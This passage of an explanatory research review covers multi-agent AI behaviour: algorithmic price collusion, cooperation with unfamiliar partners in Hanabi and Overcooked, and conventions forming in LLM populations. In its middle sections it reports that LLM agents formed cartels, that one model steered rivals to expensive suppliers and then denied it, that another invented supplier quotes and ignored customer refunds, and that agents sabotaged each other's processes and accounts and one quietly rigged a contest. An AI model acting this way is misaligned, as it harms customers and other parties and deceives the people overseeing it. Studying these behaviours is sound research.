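Here $s$ is the pair of prices from the last period, $a$ is the price the agent now sets, $\pi$ is the profit it earns, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With 15 possible prices there are 225 possible pairs, so each agent fills in a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price it could set after each pair. The agents chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest estimate.

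The researchers measured success by the share of the possible extra profit that the agents captured:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

$\Delta$ is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of exploration, it was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the most closely studied setting, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs.

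High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both agents had been charging 1.78. After the cut, the other agent lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The agents had learned to punish a price cut and then return to higher prices without being instructed to do so.

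Two controls support this reading. Agents with no memory can't punish, and they earned only slightly more than competitive profits. Agents that gave little weight to future profits behaved similarly. With $\gamma = 0.35$, $\Delta$ was 0.16, and the limited menu of prices could account for most of that. Adding sellers also lowered $\Delta$, but only modestly, to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

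Patience therefore had opposite effects in the two games. It made the apple collectors more aggressive, because removing a rival pays off later. It made the sellers more cooperative with each other, because the punishment for undercutting comes later. (Cooperation between sellers is of course bad news for their customers.)

### The same profit, a different update rule

The learning method can matter as much as the reward. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) compared two learning methods in the same simulated market, where two sellers offered identical goods with a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The sellers had no memory of past prices, and their only objective was the current period's profit, so threats of punishment could not influence their prices.

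An asynchronous learner updates its estimate of earnings only for the price it charged. A synchronous learner uses the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned, then updates all its estimates. Both always charge the price with the highest estimate.

All 100 runs with synchronous learners settled on a price of 2.13, one of the competitive equilibria, after about 105 periods. The asynchronous learners took about 4,600 periods to settle. Their median price was 8.34, and even the lowest was 5.06.

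An example shows how they get stuck. Each seller starts with estimates that are higher than any possible profit, so it tries one price after another and lowers its estimate for each. Suppose it tries 8.24 while its rival is charging less, sells nothing, and lowers its estimate for 8.24. Later, both sellers charge 8.34, split the market and earn 3.17 each. Charging 8.24 would now earn 6.24, but the asynchronous seller's estimate for that price still reflects the earlier failures. If its estimates for all the other prices have also dropped below 3.17, it never tries them again. A synchronous seller would immediately calculate the 6.24 and undercut, and its rival would then do the same.

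This resembles relative overgeneralisation in the climbing game, where agents lost reward because they gave up on an action based on results from an earlier stage of their partner's learning. The sellers, however, both earn higher profits as a result.

Random experimentation reduced the asynchronous sellers' prices only a little. Prices fell further when the sellers used the basic economic principle that demand doesn't rise when the price does, which lets a seller rule out some of its old estimates without seeing its rival's price. With five sellers, prices also stayed close to the competitive level.

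Asker and colleagues then let the sellers remember past prices and care about future profits. Synchronous learners now also charged more than the competitive price, though still much less than asynchronous ones. A comparison with sellers that couldn't react to past prices indicated that a significant part of the increase did not come from punishment. Calvano and colleagues showed convincingly that their agents punished price cuts, but other algorithms can reach similar prices without doing so. Whether agents rewarded for their own profit will collude depends on what they remember, how far ahead they look and what they learn from each sale.

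### From simulation to real markets

The usual objection is that these agents learn far too slowly. With mid-range settings, the agents that Calvano and colleagues tested took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Prices started to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face a different opponent in the market. When the researchers paired each trained agent with one from a different run, $\Delta$ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, so the earlier training still helped.

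The markets were also very simple. When another seller entered and left at random, $\Delta$ fell below 0.60, the punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, and shows in a theoretical model that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain. The formula above shows why. If both sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, but one has 0.9 and the other 0.4, the second gains by undercutting however patient the first is.

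Evidence from real markets is limited. Asker and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, in which margins rose by up to 38% around the time stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted them.

Language models largely remove the objection about time, because they have already learned about price wars in training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether such agents collude without being told to. Their agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far above. *Institutional AI* (2026) set out to replicate an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products. Those firms could remember earlier rounds but could not message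 each other, and they divided the market between them.

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026 with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In its opening message, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

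Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the first is much stronger evidence of it. Fully competitive sellers with the same costs would match prices too, but close to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report the margins in the silent version. It also doesn't report a test like Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut, which would show whether the agents punish undercutting.

The agents' similarity may have helped them agree, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

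### Training to win and being told to win

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market learned their behaviour from the profit they earned. Language models in a pricing test have fixed weights and receive the instruction "maximise your profit" in their prompt. If they collude, the test can't show whether the cause was the prompt, text about cartels in their pretraining data, or some part of their later training.

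El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did train language models on competitive success. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, and training favoured the versions that the audience preferred over a competitor's. The models became more persuasive and less honest:

| Setting | Success with the audience | Dishonest content |
|---|---|---|
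| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. As in Jha and colleagues' number task, the training reward was a better guide to the models' behaviour than the prompt.

El and Zou compared models before and after training, so their results show that pursuing an audience's approval can make models dishonest, but not how much of the dishonesty came from having a rival. A model trained to persuade the same audience without a competitor might have become dishonest in many of the same ways.

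Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, tests finished models instead. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location as its competitors. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing scheme that raised the price of bottled water to 3 dollars. The model also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later in simulated time.

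Andon Labs told each model in a later group to make more money than the others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. The model noted that price-fixing could break US competition law, then proposed minimum prices and a division of products anyway. Across all the runs, it broke 11 truces with other sellers, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi.

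The exact instruction matters. A cartel that raises every seller's profit by the same amount doesn't help any of them finish first, but breaking it might. A model therefore has an extra reason to break the cartel if it is following an instruction to beat the other sellers rather than just to earn a good profit.

The instruction can't explain everything, because all the competitors had the same one. Across six runs, customers got only $8.54 in refunds from Opus 5, compared with $655 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished ahead anyway. Opus 5 decided in one run to ignore refund requests because it saw no clear penalty for doing so. The difference must come from how the developers built and trained their models, but models from different companies differ in so many ways that the comparison can't link the unpaid refunds to any particular training objective.

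The simulation also gave the models little evidence that their actions would have consequences. They could report problems to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and had no other effect. Their behaviour may be a poor guide to how they would act in a business where managers respond to reports.

### Incompatible instructions

Agents can end up competing without being told to. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so each tried to get its own jobs accepted by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent checking is sensible for a single agent, but it jams the queue when every agent does it.

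Huang, Jiang and colleagues, including some at Microsoft Research, looked for such effects more widely in their March 2026 study, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents competed for computing resources or market share, among other tasks. The agents often coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, across repeated trials and many conditions, without being told to collude. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent this by themselves. Like Anthropic's tests, the study tested how already trained models act when resources are limited, and it doesn't show which part of their training is responsible.

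In one experiment, Anthropic gave each of three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one shared piece of software in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 trials per model.

Each agent was trying to finish an ordinary task, but the others' work on their own tasks kept undoing its progress. All the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other without being instructed to. They wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes, disabled the others' accounts, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

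How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most trials one agent locked out the others or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. In the successful trials, agents often worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, apologised in notes, and asked for a human to decide.

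Some truces began with force. Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, often locked the other agents out first and restored their access later. Anthropic takes this as a sign that skill and willingness to cooperate are separate traits, since a more capable agent can also use force sooner.

In several trials, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, privately reasoned about which measures would look neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the others accepted the result. That ended the sabotage, but two of the three agents had dropped their assigned job under a rule the agents had made up themselves.

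## Do agents trained on the same objective work with unfamiliar partners?

Researchers can test whether an objective determines agents' behaviour by training several teams on the same task with the same reward and then swapping their members. If it does, the members should be interchangeable. Often the training runs differ only in their random seed, so if the mixed teams fail, the objective must not have determined some behaviour that the teams need to succeed.

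### Self-play and cross-play

Suppose training run $i$ produces a policy $a_i$ for one role and a policy $b_i$ for the other, and $J(a, b)$ is the expected reward when $a$ and $b$ play together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of runs $i$ and $j$ as

$$XP(i,j) = \frac{J(a_i, b_j) + J(a_j, b_i)}{2}$$

When $i$ and $j$ are the same run, this is the self-play score, which measures how well agents do with partners they trained with. A large gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

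A small game from Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, shows how large the gap can be. Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both earn 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if Bob is wrong. Alice can signal for free by switching a light on or leaving it off, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (Either can also back out for a reward of 1 or less.)

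Suppose team A learns that "on" means cat and team B learns that it means dog:

| | Bob from team A | Bob from team B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice from team A | 10 | −10 |
| Alice from team B | −10 | 10 |

Both teams get the maximum score in self-play, but every mixed pair makes the worst possible guess every time. If many teams trained separately and half learned each code, pairs drawn from different teams would average about 0. Removing the wall works with any partner who can recognise a cat, but training on the team's own score would never favour it because it earns only 5.

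### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so strong players agree on extra meanings for them.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with SAD, a leading method at the time, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves (self-play) and 2.52 when paired with one another (cross-play). For example, one agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

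A game with ten levers illustrates Other-Play, the researchers' remedy. Two strangers each pull one lever and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, which earns 1 in training but only 1/9, about 0.11, on average with a partner from another run. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one whose reward distinguishes it from the others.

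Other-Play finds it by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the situations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. The method trains each agent with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling $\phi$, and looks for the pair of policies that does best on average:

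$$\max_{a,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\; J\left(a, \phi(b)\right)$$

If both agents prefer lever 3, the relabelling makes the partner pull each of the nine equal levers equally often, so they rarely match. The relabelling never moves the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 relabellings. Each agent sees its own shuffled colours in every training game, so the agents can't learn a code such as "red means play your newest card".

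Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether each of their cards is playable. These are the average scores:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to predict which agents will work with unfamiliar partners. Card prediction, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped slightly more on its own than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Other-Play also doesn't prevent all private codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after shuffling the colours.

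The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so its success with other agents didn't carry over to people.

With later methods, Hanabi agents from separate runs of one algorithm play together almost as well as agents from the same run. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents trained by ordinary self-play with a stronger push towards random exploration. These agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play. But they had learned a shared way of playing that most human players wouldn't recognise, and they averaged only 11.64 with bots trained on records of human games and 4.41 with a bot that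 follows a written set of human conventions.

Other-Play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by having agents discover useful relabellings themselves. Agents trained with 11 of these relabellings coordinated well in cross-play.

Pairing agents trained from different random seeds may not be a fair test of how they work with strangers, since real strangers would come from developers who write their own code. Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of the Other-Play training method with different technical details, used them to train agents on the card game Yokai, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Changing the seed therefore seems to be a fair substitute for changing the implementation, at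 least for this method in this game.

### Cooking with strangers

Self-play had produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, but it failed with human partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference. An agent that prepares for a perfect opponent in a two-player zero-sum game can only gain when the opponent makes a mistake, whereas an agent that counts on a perfect partner in a game with a shared reward loses when the partner makes one.

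"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn a reward for each soup they deliver. Agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves, did very well together but much worse with a model trained to imitate people. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, they kept bumping into partners who didn't walk round the counter in the same direction as they did.

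A study with 60 people showed the same pattern less strongly. Agents trained with an imitation of human play did better than self-play agents in three of the five layouts and about as well in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect the gap was smaller because people worked out their partner's habits and adjusted.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents without the human recordings in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play and saves three copies of each, one untrained, one half-trained and one fully trained. A new agent then learns to cook with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

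The new agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups when its partner was a model of human play, compared with 4.7 for an agent whose training pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The agent therefore needed practice with less skilled partners as well as with 32 sets of conventions. Increasing the training pool from 4 to 32 agents raised average deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 added almost nothing. In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained on human data, and people preferred it as a partner.

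However, all the partners in the pool had trained on the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to cook only tomato soup in a kitchen that also had onions. The agent ignored this preference and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. Training more partners from different random seeds wouldn't have helped, since none of them would have had a reason to avoid onions.

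Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work if an agent had to cope with many layouts. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself, but in a new kitchen each time. Because the pots' positions changed, a habit such as "always use the top pot" was of little use.

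This agent had never seen the five standard kitchen layouts, but it did better on them with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained on them. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, the strongest single-kitchen method in the comparison, had learned to handle new partners only in kitchens they had trained in, and both scored zero on 100 other new kitchens.

The results were more mixed when the agents played with 80 people. In two of the standard kitchens, the agent trained on many kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T, which was trained in those kitchens. People still rated the agent trained on many kitchens as easier to work with, and it bumped into them less often. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues think it had learned a general habit of keeping out of its partner's way, which sometimes lowered the score.

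### Partners that teach agents to cooperate

In Overcooked, both cooks benefit from every soup, so the only difficulty is coordinating. When agents have individual rewards, their training partners can also determine whether they cooperate at all.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, both agents earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Each agent's training objective was its own reward.

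Every agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple players that never learned. Each simple player had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had, so they had to work it out during the game.

Agents trained in this mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other. In two controls with the same payoffs, the agents ended up defecting. One group trained only with other learning agents, and the other trained in the mixed pool but received a description of each opponent at the start of the game. Cooperation therefore required both a varied pool and agents that had to discover who they were playing.

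Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, and tested each separately. Agents that face many unknown opponents learn to adapt during a game, which makes them open to extortion. Suppose an extorter cooperates in 60% of rounds if its opponent always cooperates, and defects in every round if it doesn't. The opponent averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round by always cooperating, which is better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection. The extorter averages 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards full cooperation.

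The evidence comes from small recurrent networks playing one game with two actions. The researchers used two learning algorithms. With the more standard one, some pairs of extorters went back to defecting. With the other, the control without simple players also changed the data that the agents saw before reinforcement learning, so the absence of those players may not explain the whole difference.

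VentureBeat described the method as a way to train language-model agents. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told the outlet that developers could reproduce the effect with standard algorithms by varying the agents' prompts, training or policies. That may be right, but the experiments didn't include any language models.

### Do language models already share our conventions?

People can often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to more than 20 models. Since language models learn from human writing, models from different companies might choose the same focal points.

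Hayler and colleagues found that agents trained on the same objective often don't work well with unfamiliar partners. In the cat and dog game, they told each model that its partner would be an independently developed agent and that it should aim for a high score with such partners. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code would be arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. As Bob, GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall.

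The models did worse when they were told that they were playing with a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned the light on regardless of the animal, so its copy could not use the light to tell what the animal was.

Shared associations sometimes helped unfamiliar partners coordinate. In a similar game with observations labelled A and C and actions labelled 1 and 2, programs written by the models nearly always matched A with 1. They therefore scored higher than older methods, which ignore labels and take the safe option. But with the cat and dog, some programs matched the alphabetically first animal with "on", while others matched it with "off", which they treated as 0. The animals' alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

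Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a written principle to avoid any code that an equally good one could replace. All the models then removed the wall, but they became too cautious in games where partners have time to build a convention as they play.

Scores don't always collapse in mixed teams, however. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one or more copies of o4-mini scored between those averages.

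Chirra and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. Each model had up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. It could run and revise its program, but could only see how the program performed when paired with itself. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

The table gives average scores across six kitchens from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. Mistakes can push scores below zero. The figures for the older methods come from earlier tests.

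| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Some programs signalled which convention they would use, detected when a partner departed from it, and switched to a new one.

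Better models probably explain part of the improvement on Hayler and colleagues' results, since weaker models did worse in the kitchens too. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which coordinated well in the kitchens, removed the wall in the cat and dog game far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The kitchen programs also had advantages that the cat and dog players lacked, because the models could test and revise the programs, and partners had a whole episode to adjust to each other.

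Knowledge of human conventions explains some of the success. With the Hanabi bot that follows written human conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points without any description of those conventions, while the best older method scored 5.56. Given the written conventions, they averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation for the kitchen results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the models' programs also worked together in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. Still, Chirra and colleagues couldn't measure how much the models' shared training data helped.

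When the researchers instead asked for the highest possible self-play score, stronger models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A more capable model is better at finding private conventions when its objective covers only its own team.

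## How do group size and network shape change the outcome?

Agents from separate training runs often fail to make the same choice when they need to, while copies of one model tend to make the same choice even when they would do better to differ. Copies share a policy, so if they also see the same input, they make each choice with the same probabilities. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 copies started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive. Although the agents could all message each other, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

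### Nine jobs and two servers

Duplicate projects waste effort, but the amount is hard to measure. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a task where the waste is easy to count. Nine agents each have one job and one round left to run it. In that round, server A can complete six jobs and server B two. A has just recovered from a failure. The status report still lists it as down, but the agents also see a record of a job that A completed a round earlier. Each agent aims to complete its own job and can't see the others' choices.

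If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of completed jobs is

$$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

When seven agents choose A and two choose B, they complete eight jobs, the most possible. If all nine choose A, they complete only six and B is idle. In that case, any one agent could have guaranteed itself a job by choosing B instead of taking a 6/9 chance on A.

Identical agents with identical prompts can't reliably split seven to two between the servers, but they could get close by choosing at random. If each chose server A, the larger one, with probability of about 0.74, they would complete 7.40 jobs on average. None of the five models Ezaki and colleagues tested did that well. Four sent almost every job to A and averaged between 6.00 and 6.04. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent about two-thirds of its jobs to the smaller server and averaged 4.88. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A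 every time, even when told that nine agents were competing.

The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers equally often, so only the grouping changed. These are the average numbers of completed jobs, out of a possible eight:

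| Number in the prompt | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Sol seems to have compared its number with a threshold. In a related test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but did so in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Agents in a group that all had the same number therefore tended to make the same choice. In 17 of 24 such groups everyone chose A, and in the other seven most agents chose B. When agents in a group had different numbers, some chose A and others chose B.

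Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 with common numbers and 158 times with different ones. A researcher testing agents one at a time would have found no difference between the two conditions, although groups in one condition completed two more jobs each than groups in the other.

How well this remedy works depends on the model. Haiku ignored the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna nearly did. Haiku and Sol both averaged 7.46 jobs when the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A. Stating only the rule for B helped Haiku but lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many agents with higher numbers also used B.

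The harm from crowding also depends on group size. Haiku and Luna lost nothing by sending every job to A when only six were pending, but the same policy with the same goal was wasteful in a group of nine.

### A warning that defeats itself

In an earlier study by the same researchers, the agents had 60 rounds to learn from their mistakes. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute on two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ agents take a road, the trip lasts $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the previous five days, plus a broadcast that went to all of them:

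| Broadcast | Typical average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a broadcast warning, almost every agent changed roads each morning and the traffic jam moved with them, much like the fast learners in Bielawski and colleagues' two-road model. The warning stopped the switching but left about 96% of the agents on one road. With 47 agents on that road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need only 26.4 minutes, but few switched. The imbalance persisted in all ten runs when the researchers extended them to 100 rounds.

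The researchers analysed the agents' explanations from one run, and 89% of the stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Each agent apparently stayed put because it expected the others to leave, so the expected switching did not happen. The agents kept doing this even though their goal was a short trip and they had repeatedly experienced long ones.

The full effect appears only under fairly specific conditions. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning mode on moved in the same direction but didn't lock onto one road. One rewording of the warning reduced the average trip to 83 minutes. Groups of 20 people who received the original tip and warning stayed close to an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

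### How a population settles on a name

Similar agents should have an advantage when they need to agree. The standard test is the naming game, which repeatedly draws two agents at random from a population. Each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain if the names match and lose if they don't, and each then learns what the other picked. Agents earn nothing extra if the whole population agrees.

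In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 copies of a language model and ten letters as the names. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. They remembered their last five encounters, and their prompt didn't mention a population. Early pairs rarely matched, but once a letter got slightly ahead, more agents had it in memory and chose it, which led to more matches. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by round 15. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

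Some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good. By contrast, left and right won about equally often for Claus and Boutilier's pairs of learners. When the list included the whole alphabet, the agents strongly preferred A from their first move, and the population always settled on it. But some letters won more often even when the agents had no initial preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens with Llama 3.1 70B and the letters Q and M. An agent with an empty memory picks M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. After one encounter, it almost always repeats a letter that matched and switches after a mismatch. That rule treats both letters alike, so the overall split stays close to even.

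They diverge at the third choice. After failing to match on both letters, an agent that played M first returns to M 85% of the time, while an agent that played Q first returns to Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. Across the likely histories, M now has a 56% share, so agents meet M more often, match on it more often and become even more likely to choose it.

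Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it doesn't show up in agents tested in isolation. That is true of agents with empty memories, but the asymmetry is still a property of the individual policy. A tester who knows which histories a group will produce can find it by giving a single agent an invented history.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

In a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible five-encounter memory. With this table, they could simulate populations of any size without running the model again. The simulations closely matched populations of actual language models.

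Researchers tested eleven pairs of words on four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a preference that single agents already had, and sometimes created a new one. Llama 3.1, for example, prefers "straight" to "gay" when it has no memory, but populations of six or more lean towards "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial tendencies for "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi-4 populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

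Outcomes also became more predictable as populations grew. To see roughly why, suppose each agent independently chooses M with probability 0.563, the figure from Llama's third choice. In a group of 25, Q still gets a majority about a quarter of the time, and early luck like this can decide the winner. In a group of 1,001, Q gets a majority less than once in 10,000 tries. Flint and colleagues found that every combination of model and word pair had a threshold size, above which any population that agreed at all agreed on the same word. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for one pair and around 10,000 for another. (Large Llama populations sometimes failed to agree, for instance on "old" or "young".)

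The reward is the same for both words at every group size, so it can't be used to predict which word a group will adopt. A better predictor is a table of how the policy responds to different histories. It works best for the largest groups, which are the hardest to test directly.

Ashery and colleagues tested how many agents it takes to overturn an established convention. They let a population settle on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. The naturally favoured letter was harder to dislodge. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any added agents.

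### How many agents can agree

In the naming game, agents meet one partner at a time and earn points for matching. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment without pairing or rewards. Half the agents began with one arbitrary opinion and half with another. The program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's current opinions, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory. The researchers kept swapping the names of the two opinions to cancel out any preference for a name.

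Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is roughly

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

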